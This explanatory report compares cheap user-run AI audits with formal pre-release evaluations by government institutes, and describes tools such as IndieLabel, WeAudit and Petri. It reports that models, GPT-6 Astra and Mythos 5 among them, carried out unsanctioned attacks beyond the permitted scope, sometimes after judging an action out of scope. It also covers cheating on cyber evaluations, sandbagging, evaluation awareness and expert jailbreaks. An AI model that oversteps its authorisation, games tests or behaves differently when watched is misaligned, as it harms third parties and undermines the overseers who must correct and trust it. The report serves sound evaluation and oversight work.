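# Lightweight User-Facing AI Audits and Formal Pre-Deployment Evaluation

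## What are lightweight audits and formal pre-deployment evaluations?

A lightweight audit is a test of an AI system that an individual or small team can run cheaply, usually with only an ordinary user's access. One example is asking a chatbot the same medical question in English and Turkish, then comparing the answers. In a formal pre-deployment evaluation, a specialist body runs structured tests on a model before its release, under an agreement with the developer. For example, an institute might receive an unreleased model, spend weeks giving it tasks such as breaking into a simulated company network, and tell the developer how far the model got.

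*Do LLMs Provide Consistent Answers to Health-Related Questions across Languages?* (2025) reports a larger version of the medical comparison. Researchers asked language models health questions in English, German, Turkish and other languages, and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judge whether the answers agreed. In the disease categories with the most disagreement, GPT-4o marked as inconsistent an average of about 72% of the answers that referred to guidelines and evidence. The models are old and a language model did the grading, so the figure is not a reliable estimate for today's chatbots.

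A mismatch is also not necessarily a failure. In *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States whether a model should give the same medical answer in every language or adapt it to the culture. Anthropologists favoured adaptation, while medical professionals and language-technology researchers were divided. Medical guidelines also differ between countries. For osteoporosis, the American guideline combines bone density with a risk calculator of about ten variables, while German-speaking countries use a tool with around fifty variables besides bone density, gender and age. A user who gets two different answers therefore still has to decide whether the difference is a defect. Testers in lightweight audits often have to set the standard for a correct answer themselves.

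The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, ran a formal pre-deployment evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to see whether the model would attack software outside the permitted scope when told to complete a cybersecurity exercise. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that every action took place in a simulation and that the testers switched off the model's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block such activity. Astra completed a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they depend on) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). An ordinary customer could not have obtained these results, because customers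 did not yet have access to the model and could not switch off its filters.

| | Lightweight audit | Formal pre-deployment evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | A user, a journalist, a researcher, a small team | A government institute or a specialist firm |
| When | Usually after release | Before release |
| With what access | The public product | An unreleased version, sometimes with filters switched off |
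| For how long | Minutes to days | Often weeks, after months of preparation |
| What question | Does this product fail in the way I intend to use it? | Could this model enable serious harm, and do its protections hold? |
| What decision | Whether to rely on the product, adopt it or report a fault | Whether to release the model, and under what restrictions |

Running costs explain little of this contrast. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network for measuring hacking ability, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Yet a median run on it by GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor model, took about 15 hours and cost $168. A hobbyist could pay that but could not easily get the network, or a copy of the model without its public guardrails.

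The last two rows of the table are related because testers choose their questions with a decision in mind. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI works on cyberthreats, chemical and biological weapons and the manipulation of human behaviour. Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes as recent. Test results about such dangers can delay, restrict or stop a model's release at a decision point called a release gate. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, after additional evaluations, the company placed Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety framework, a level that requires stronger safeguards before release.

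The developer decides whether outside testers get access to a model. British testing was still voluntary in August 2026, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). The following month, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in about a month.

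Lightweight audits inform smaller decisions that many more people face, such as a patient deciding whether to trust an answer or a school deciding whether to buy a product. A tester may also send a flaw report, a structured account of a failure, to someone who can act on it.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

The medical comparison is lightweight, user-facing, informal and done after release. These four properties often occur together, but they are distinct. A lightweight audit takes little money and effort. A user-facing audit tests the product as people use it, with its interface and filters in place. An audit is informal when the tester has no agreement with the developer and follows no fixed protocol. "After release" refers only to when the audit is done.

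The Astra test does not fit this pattern. AISI ran it with Petri, a free automated auditor in which a language model writes test conversations and conducts them with the model under test. Anyone with some programming skill can run Petri on a public model. The institute used this lightweight tool in a formal pre-release evaluation, on a configuration that no user would encounter. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes how developers also run automated tests before release, alongside specialist human testers. Such in-house work can be cheap and take place before release, but it lacks the outside body that makes an evaluation formal in the sense used here.

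An audit can also be small, follow a strict protocol and come after the developer's release. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) consider a Norwegian public agency that must choose a language model for public-service guidance but finds no suitable safety benchmark in Norwegian. They worked through the choice themselves as a demonstration, and no agency made a purchase based on it. They compared two existing model families, Borealis and Gemma 3, at four sizes each, on 36 scenarios with five turns of conversation and ten repeats. Borealis had the higher average score at every size, although the gap at the smallest size was within the noise. In the scenarios about language, however, Borealis had more of the most severe failures at three of the four sizes, which the average scores alone would not have shown.

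For such an agency, the audit comes before deployment, even though the developer released the model long ago. "Deployment" can mean the developer's release or an organisation's adoption, and mixing up the two causes a lot of confusion over who should test what. In this report, "pre-deployment" means before the developer's release unless the text mentions an adopter.

*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) recommends field testing, in which hundreds or thousands of people use a system over several sessions while evaluators record what they do. Field testing is user-facing, but it needs research protocols, randomisation and a protected environment, and evaluators can run it before release. Formal bodies also test systems after release. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, for example, lists testing by AISI both before and after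 deployment.

### The basic vocabulary

Red-teaming is deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. A survey of red-teaming tools for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University compares it to hiring people to break into a bank. The bank must first decide which kind of thief to test against, because a team imitating burglars needs lockpicks, while a team imitating con artists needs personnel files. A bank that keeps out the burglars may still be vulnerable to the con artists. Red-teamers make the same decision by defining a threat model, which describes the system, its possible weaknesses, and the people and circumstances that could expose them. Many lightweight audits involve no red-teaming; the person with the medical question, for example, is not trying to make the system fail.

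An automated test uses up to three models. The target model is the one being tested. The automated auditor plays the user, writing a message, reading the target's reply and writing the next message. After a set number of turns, a judge model, which is also a language model, grades the transcript. In the Norwegian demonstration, the judge gave each scenario a severity grade from 0 (the worst failure) to 4, and the researchers averaged these grades into a score out of 100. Judge models are now routine. The CSET survey found that over half of the tools that could test a model directly used AI scorers, and that none explicitly provided for human scoring.

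Most outsiders have black-box access, which means they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's weights, internal states or training. They also use the model with safeguards (refusal training, filters and monitoring) intended to stop it from giving harmful help. A black-box tester who gets a refusal therefore learns something about the whole product but much less about the underlying model. Formal evaluators who remove the safeguards learn more about the model but less about the product, and AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that its results do not reflect performance with safeguards engaged, as in public use.

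Elicitation is the effort an evaluator puts into getting a model to show its full capability or a behaviour of interest. OpenAI's account of outside cyber evaluations involving its models gives two examples from AISI's work: the institute disabled GPT-5.6 Sol's classifiers to measure underlying capability, and it allowed live internet access so that the model could download tools as a human attacker would. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. Even after months of work on Zero Energy, AISI presented the results as minimum capabilities. Lightweight tools have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports experiments in which giving Petri's auditor a codebase sometimes reduced the behaviour it was meant to elicit.

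The attack success rate is the share of red-teaming attempts judged to have produced a failure. If a team makes 200 attempts and the judge marks 30 as failures, the rate is 30/200, or 15%. The rate depends on both the attempts and the judge. The 29.2% for Astra is the share of runs in which the model itself carried out an attack. It is not an attack success rate, because nobody was attacking the model.

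Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. AISI named a version of it, awareness of the simulation, as the main limitation of the Astra results. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the real-world property it is said to measure. Gautam and colleagues' checks show that their scores respond to differences between models, but they leave it to local experts to establish whether a higher score means a safer public service in Norway.

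### Kinds of lightweight audit

The simplest kind of lightweight audit is unaided use, in which someone notices an odd answer, tries a few variations and perhaps posts the result. It costs nothing, and the tester knows the setting in which the failure matters. Its weakness is that the record may be only a few screenshots.

In other audits, software suggests what to try or organizes the results, and a person decides what is wrong with an answer. Of the 23 tools and resources in the CSET survey, five only assisted testers in this way, for example by generating prompts, and could not access the target system. The other 18 could run tests directly.

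Automated auditors also conduct the conversation. Petri is built for discovery, so it tries many situations, grades the transcripts on 38 default dimensions and leaves a human to read the interesting ones. SimpleAudit, the tool Gautam and colleagues wrote for their Norwegian comparison, keeps the scenarios and grading rules fixed so that a small team can compare models and repeat the comparison after an update.

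Finally, in public red-teaming exercises, members of the public red-team one or more AI systems under common rules. Schwartz and colleagues argue that participants who are not experts in attacking AI can find real-world failures and unplanned uses that experts would not consider, such as breakdowns across cultures and languages. These exercises take little work for participants but a fair amount for organisers, who have to write the rules, define violations and protect people from distressing material.

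### Where the idea of user auditing came from

Researchers had been auditing algorithms from the outside for years before chatbots became common, typically by sending a website many automated queries or by hiring people online to do small assigned tasks. Experts chose the question in all these designs, but in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) drew attention to cases in which users chose it. They defined everyday algorithm auditing as the ways users detect, understand or interrogate problematic machine behaviour through their day-to-day use of a system. The related term "user-driven audit" refers to an audit in which a system's users, rather than its developers or hired experts, choose what to test and judge what counts as a failure.

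Their best-known case began on Twitter, when a researcher named Madland posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague and the site's automatic cropping cut the colleague out. Other users posted their own pictures, checked one another's findings and argued over explanations. The company had said it tested the cropping for bias before using it. In another example, a product team spent many months removing gender and racial bias from an image-captioning system, and learned only after launch that the system was labelling mosques and synagogues as "churches".

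Shen and colleagues argue from such cases that everyday users notice harmful behaviour that organised audits miss. Their explanation is mostly that some failures appear only in circumstances the developers did not foresee, and some are visible only to people with a particular background. For example, a team without anyone who attends a mosque may never think to upload a picture of one. Technical skill matters less in their explanation, although several of their "everyday" auditors had a great deal of it. Latanya Sweeney, a professor of government and technology, began her study of online advertising after she saw her own name linked to an arrest record in a search.

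Shen and colleagues collected 15 cases, starting with prominent ones they already knew and adding others from news and social media. These cases show that users sometimes catch problems that organised testing missed, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens or how many user complaints were mistaken, because complaints that led to nothing rarely make the news.

None of the 15 cases involved a chatbot, and the harms were mostly unfair or degrading treatment, which the people affected can often recognise immediately. Users can see that a caption is wrong when it labels a synagogue as a church, but they have no comparable way to tell whether a model's answer would really help someone build a weapon.

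## What does a formal pre-deployment evaluation do that an outsider cannot?

Formal evaluators can get two things they need to judge whether a model's answers would help someone do dangerous laboratory work: specialists to compare the model with, and a version of the model that will answer the questions. They can also test before release, when a bad result can still lead the developer to hold the model back. An outsider with enough money could get some of these advantages, but only the developer can provide the unreleased, unfiltered model, and that access can easily stop, as AISI found in September 2026.

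### Agreements and the choice of threat

An evaluation begins with an access agreement. On 5 May 2026 the American institute, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. According to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by CAISI's parent agency, NIST, the agreements cover tests before release, assessments afterwards, joint research, and work in classified environments. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, and developers frequently gave it versions with reduced or removed safeguards. NIST named none of those models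 and gave no results, so the count doesn't show whether any of the testing changed a release.

AISI works under similar voluntary agreements. It has no legal power to make a company share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026).

The evaluator then decides which dangers to test for. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 and covering more than 30 systems, lists cyber capabilities, chemistry and biology, autonomous capabilities, loss of human control, the strength of safeguards, and effects on society such as emotional dependence. The list is broad by national security standards, but it would not lead an evaluator to check whether a hospital's chatbot gives the same advice in Turkish as in English.

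Once evaluators have chosen a threat, they have to turn it into a task. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, describes how the institute began with public capture-the-flag challenges, in which the attacker breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text. These were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and represented defenders' monitoring poorly, so AISI started to build its own cyber ranges, simulated networks designed around the attacks it worries about.

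### The test of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Later that month, AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which covers both kinds of test. On expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. But each challenge tests one skill in isolation, while a real attacker has to chain dozens of steps across several machines.

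AISI tested the model on a range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours, a figure based on judgement rather than timed attempts. The model had ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). It finished the attack in three of them and completed 22 steps on average. No model had finished it before. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

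Three successes in ten attempts show that the model can complete the attack, which was the main question. They give only a rough estimate of the success rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 65%.

The result is harder to interpret outside the simulation. AISI told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. The range had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered. It was just as careful in interpreting Mythos Preview's failure to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which concerns industrial control systems. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

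These results soon became outdated. AISI later reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model (a version saved later in its development) finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. An evaluation applies to the version tested, and the developer can keep improving the model afterwards without renaming it.

AISI responded to such progress with harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes one with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. However, a configuration error let both models start further inside the network than AISI intended, although still without login credentials. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's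 hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the range also had no human defenders. Its designers had switched off one of Windows' built-in protections because it worked badly in the simulation. The test therefore still differed from a real company's network, despite months of expert preparation.

### Elicitation and human experts

A model's score depends heavily on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions. AISI reports that it spent two weeks improving one model's scaffold on a separate set of development tasks, which raised the model's success rate on cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. AISI's best scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed. Two competent teams could therefore test the same model on the same tasks and publish quite different scores.

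Short testing windows are a problem here because two weeks is a large part of an evaluation that lasts only weeks, and a range that takes five months to build must be ready before the model arrives. Allowing more tokens per attempt also helps. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit. An outsider who types a few requests into a chat window uses far less preparation and far fewer tokens, so a poor performance is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

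In chemistry and biology, AISI compares models with human experts. It uses two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each. People with doctorates or equivalent professional experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. By late 2025, the best models scored up to 60% higher than the biology experts in relative terms, which corresponds to a score of about 61%.

AISI also compares people who have a model with people who don't, because good answers to questions do not prove that a beginner could do the work. Non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology procedure compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), 54% of the group with models would have. AISI also checked some model-written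 protocols in a real laboratory.

Most of this work requires specialists and a laboratory more than privileged access. A university could do much of it if the model did not refuse. AISI uses language models to grade many of the answers and is still working on how to validate those graders, so it is no better off than a small team in this respect.

### Removing the filters and containing the agent

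AISI's September 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra depended on access that no ordinary user has. AISI ran the model with its cyber classifiers off, so it could observe what the model chose to do in cases where the classifiers might have blocked it.

The transcripts reveal more than the 29.2% rate of completed supply-chain attacks. Help Net Security reports that Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets after AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra often asked for permission first. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. In other cases it reasoned that an action was out of scope and went ahead anyway, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release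 after safety tests raise concerns*. A tester who saw only the final outcome would have trouble telling whether Astra had misunderstood an instruction or disregarded it.

Agents can act on the world during a test, so evaluators also need an environment that contains them. AISI learned this from its own failure in a cybersecurity challenge, which it ran 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled.

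AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped from anything. CyberScoop reports that the institute conceded its design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree", but said it had not anticipated the extent or severity. The programmer Simon Willison thought attacks on real targets were to be expected with no network sandboxing and the filters off. His criticism of the set-up seems right, but the models still went beyond the task. On 1 October AISI described security changes to its evaluations, and it ran the Zero Energy tests with the internet off. Individuals who give an agent internet access for a home-made test take a similar risk without a security team.

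### How long do safeguards hold?

AISI's experts also test safeguards by posing as attackers and trying to extract answers that the developer's policy forbids. By December 2025, they had found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system they had tested.

AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the first system's safeguards and more than 7 hours to defeat the second's, about 40 times as long. Once found, both attacks worked about equally well. AISI attributes the improvement to extra layers of protection, and it saw much less progress in other categories of request and in other developers' systems.

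An amateur who tries for an hour to get past a chatbot's safeguards and fails has learned little about how strong they are. AISI's expert defeated the second system within a working day, but AISI expects that a novice would take far longer, so the amateur would almost certainly have failed against that system too. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose such an attempt fails 98% of the time against a system that an expert can defeat in seven hours, and 99.9% of the time against one that resists experts for weeks. Someone who initially thought the chatbot was equally likely to be either system should, after the failure, raise the probability that it is the stronger one from 50% to only 50.5%.

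An hour of user testing is slightly more useful for ruling out very weak protection, since AISI found that basic, widely available attacks still worked on some recent systems. A successful attack would be much more informative than a failed one. But AISI cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the answer may be wrong or useless to a beginner.

Expert hours may also be becoming less useful as a measure. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can find jailbreaks, seven hours of a specialist's time no longer measures the effort an attacker needs.

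### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness weakens formal tests in particular, because an artificial environment contains clues that it is a test. In an April 2026 experiment, AISI placed an open-source agent in a sandbox on its research platform. AISI reports that, despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some research activities.

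The resulting error can go in either direction, because a model may attack more freely than it would on a real network if it believes the network is simulated, or behave better than usual if it expects someone to grade its conduct. AISI could not say which effect, if either, shaped the Astra results. After reading the transcripts and considering earlier incidents, it judged only that the model could possibly attempt such behaviour outside a simulation. The actions on the live internet make that judgement more plausible, although they mostly involved a different developer's model.

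A related problem is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on capability tests. AISI confirmed that models can do this when told to, but by December 2025 it had not caught one doing so unprompted during its tests. Cheating inflates scores instead, and in July 2026 AISI reported finding it in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider it together with the findings on evaluation awareness. Ordinary users have an advantage over institutes here, because when they notice a bad answer while using a chatbot for real work, they are observing the deployed system with no test for the model to recognise.

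### Is black-box access enough?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues gave the best-known argument for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They argue that an auditor who sees only inputs and outputs can miss rare failures, cannot easily tell which component caused a result, and has little means of explaining it. White-box access, which includes the model's weights and internal activity, lets auditors search for failures more efficiently, study their causes, and retrain the model to uncover hidden abilities. They also recommend "outside-the-box" access to training data, documentation and the developer's internal test results. They respond to concerns about leaks by arguing that developers can provide all this access through restricted interfaces, on the developers' premises and under legal agreements.

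AISI's work on sandbagging partially tests Casper and colleagues' argument. The institute compared black-box monitors, which read a model's outputs and written reasoning, with white-box probes, which look for signs of deception in its internal activity. The results on small models support the argument, since the probes worked well at every level of task difficulty while the monitors became less accurate as tasks got harder. But both methods lost accuracy on a larger model doing a more complex task with tools.

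The Mythos Preview and Astra evaluations complicate the argument further, because their main results are counts of what the models did, which an evaluator can obtain without seeing any weights. The decisive privilege in the Astra test was permission to run an unreleased model with its filters off. This is much less access than Casper and colleagues ask for, and a developer can grant it without handing over the model.

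That conclusion holds best for claims that a product is safe. An auditor with black-box access who tries a limited number of inputs and finds no fault rarely has enough evidence to say there is none. The same access is often enough to show that a product has a fault, because a reproducible harmful answer is harmful however little access the tester had.

Outsiders also have fuller access to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can examine these models and run them without the filters that a company adds to a hosted service. In 2026 AISI found that two recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. So for some questions about capability, formal evaluators are several months ahead of outsiders.

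### From the findings to the release decision

Testers report to the developer, who can fix a fault before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI's pre-deployment work with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. Outsiders see much less of what testers find. The Trends Report combines results across models, withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, and does not name the system whose safeguards testers bypassed in 10 minutes. These precautions are sensible, but without the name, customers cannot know to avoid that system.

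Evaluation results can also be published after a model's release. AISI published the Zero Energy results on 1 December 2026, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber assistance.

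The developer makes the final decision on whether to release a model. Eastern Eye reports that OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, and that the company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation. The tests stopped this release, but OpenAI ran them and set the bar itself.

### The access dispute of 2026

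In September 2026 AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a British parliamentary committee that the institute had not received Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations. De Zoete added that AISI still had pre-release access to some of the most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

Politico then reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. Politico attributed the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A senior American official said the government wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models, and described this as existing policy for every new frontier model. A British official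 confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. AISI had no legal claim to the models, so a request was enough to withhold them.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had lifted the restriction, so American developers could again share models with AISI before release. Reuters, whose report ran in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), received no immediate response from Trump's representatives or the two companies. Also in October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was confident of continued access, but told reporters that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence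 of any outcome", according to The Indian Express.

By December 2026 AISI again had pre-release access to at least OpenAI's newest models, as its work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows. It is less clear whether AISI had access to Anthropic's, because Narayan did not list every model under test and the one he named was Google's. The arrangement is still voluntary, so a developer or the American government could withhold the next model, as they did in September.

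## How do the lightweight tools work?

The tools in this section do not require an agreement with the developer, but some need material that developers usually keep private. They also differ in how much of the work a person does.

### IndieLabel: predicting one user's opinions

A user who objects to a few decisions by a content-moderation system hasn't shown a pattern, and few volunteers would label thousands of comments to find one. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) presents IndieLabel, a tool that predicts how a user would label all of those comments from the few they label themselves. Lam and colleagues tried it on Perspective API, which publishers use to score how toxic a comment is.

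Suppose a user suspects that the moderation system penalises her community's slang. She first labels about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic", as Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) explains. IndieLabel then takes about 30 seconds to train a model that predicts how she would label a much larger set. The model uses collaborative filtering, which means it finds raters of the moderation system's training data who have agreed with her so far and predicts her labels from theirs.

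A toy example with two raters shows the idea. The numbers and the weighting rule are invented, and 5 means "extremely toxic".

| Comment | Rater A | Rater B | The user |
|---|---|---|---|
| An open insult | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A reclaimed slur, used among friends | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Veiled hostility to migrants | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Another reclaimed slur | 1 | 5 | ? |

On the first three comments, the user's labels differ from A's by a total of 1 point and from B's by 6. If each rater's weight is 1 ÷ (1 + difference), A's weight is 1/2 and B's is 1/7. The user's predicted label for the last comment is then (1/2 × 1 + 1/7 × 5) ÷ (1/2 + 1/7), or about 1.9. A simple average of the two raters' labels would be 3. If the moderation system gives this comment a 4, the tool has found a likely disagreement between the user and the system.

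The user then picks a topic, either from a menu or by typing a string of related words. IndieLabel charts the comments to show where the system agrees with her predicted labels and where it differs. She reads some of the comments, selects examples and writes a report for the developer. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

The predictions depend on the raters. If none of them shares the user's view of reclaimed slurs, the tool will probably predict labels she would disagree with, so she needs to read the comments before reporting them. She can also label more examples to improve the predictions.

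Lam and colleagues had 17 non-technical participants use IndieLabel. The participants found problems that formal audits had already identified and others that had received little attention. For example, the software they audited missed veiled hate and wrongly flagged slurs that marginalised communities had reclaimed. Participants sometimes disagreed. Stanford HAI reports that some objected to a slur for people with an intellectual disability only when it was used as an insult, while others thought it had no place in their community. IndieLabel shows these disagreements, but the developer still has to decide which standard to apply.

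### WeAudit: finding problems and discussing them

IndieLabel works on a fixed collection of comments. A generative model produces new output for each prompt, so its auditors also have to decide which prompts to try. Deng et al. (2025) built WeAudit to help ordinary users do this with text-to-image models.

WeAudit organises an audit into two loops, Investigate and Deliberate, which cover six activities: explore, inspect, reflect, report, discuss and verify. Auditors look for suspicious output in the Investigate loop, and use the Deliberate loop to work out what it means and whether other people see the same problem. The loops intersect, so an auditor can go back and try new prompts after reading another user's remark.

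Suppose an auditor compares images for "Indian people" with images for "Pakistani people". Either set might look unremarkable by itself, but if one showed mostly offices and the other mostly villages, the auditor could report a specific difference. Other users can then discuss and check the finding. Their agreement would suggest that it isn't just one person's impression, but the auditor would need to run the same prompts repeatedly to learn how often the image model produces the problem.

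*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) reports that WeAudit's users found subtle failures in a several-week field study that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. AI practitioners found the resulting reports actionable and were interested in adding them to their regular evaluations. However, several of the same researchers worked on both papers, and the practitioners' interest is weaker evidence than a change to a model would be.

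### Petri: from one instruction to a scored transcript

A Petri audit begins with a short text from the user, which Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* calls a seed instruction. One example seed has the automated auditor play someone who is near the start of a manic episode without realising it, to see whether the target model will support irrational or destructive plans.

The auditor first plans the scenario and prepares what the target will receive, including a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's first message), an opening message and sometimes a set of tools. The tools are fake, so if the target tries to read an email, for instance, the auditor makes up the contents. In the example, the opening message comes from a user who has been awake for two days and wants to empty their savings that night and drive to Nevada.

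The conversation continues until the auditor ends it or reaches a limit (30 turns by default). The auditor can also return to an earlier point and try a different message. Only the auditor keeps a record of the abandoned part. For example, if the target urged the user to talk to someone they trust, the auditor might go back and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip, without mentioning the savings.

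The judge model then reads the whole transcript, including the abandoned parts, and scores it from 1 to 10 on each dimension, citing numbered messages as evidence. Meridian Labs describes a typical result as 6 for unprompted sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), 4 for concerning behaviour and 1 for evaluation awareness.

A person should check the score of 6 before relying on it. The judge's explanation refers to warning signs in the original message, but if the auditor took the target back to an earlier point, the target may never have seen that message. Helping someone plan a road trip is a failure only if the new version of the message still contained a warning sign.

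The judge also grades the audit itself, scoring whether the auditor carried out a valid scenario, whether the conversation got stuck and how realistic the set-up looked. These scores matter because auditors can make basic mistakes. In the pilot study published with the first release, Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook itself for the target about 10% of the time when acting as the auditor, according to Anthropic's *Petri* (2025).

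Researchers can go beyond the scores, as Anthropic's team did in its work on whistleblowing. The team read transcripts in which models, placed in fictional organisations, tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders. They identified four factors that might explain the behaviour and varied them in controlled tests. The models reported less often when the organisation's leaders appeared uninvolved. They also sometimes reported companies for harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean, which suggests that they were partly responding to how suspicious the story sounded. Petri produced the conversations, and the researchers came up with the explanations and designed the tests.

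### Versions, speed and cost

Anthropic released Petri in October 2025. At first, its conversations did not sound human, which could help a target recognise the test. For example, the auditor used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people did in a large collection of real chats. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes changes meant to make the tests more realistic, along with 70 new scenarios.

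Petri 3.0 followed in May 2026, when Anthropic also handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). The new version lets users change the auditor and target components separately. An add-on called Dish can test a model with the system prompt and surrounding software it has in actual use. Outsiders may not have that prompt or software, so Dish may help them less than it helps the developer.

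Anthropic says the handover will keep Petri independent of any AI lab, so that people across the industry see its results as neutral. Independent maintenance helps, but users who keep the default scenarios and scoring rules still rely on choices made partly at Anthropic. The library now has over 170 built-in seeds, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, which describes the tool as a collaboration with AISI's red team.

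Anthropic says a researcher using Petri can often explore a behaviour with only minutes of hands-on effort. Its best example is a test of how much models rely on their written reasoning. Building the test from scratch took more than an afternoon, and recreating it in Petri took about 15 minutes. The comparison probably overstates the time Petri saves, because the team recreated the test months later, when they already knew what it should look like.

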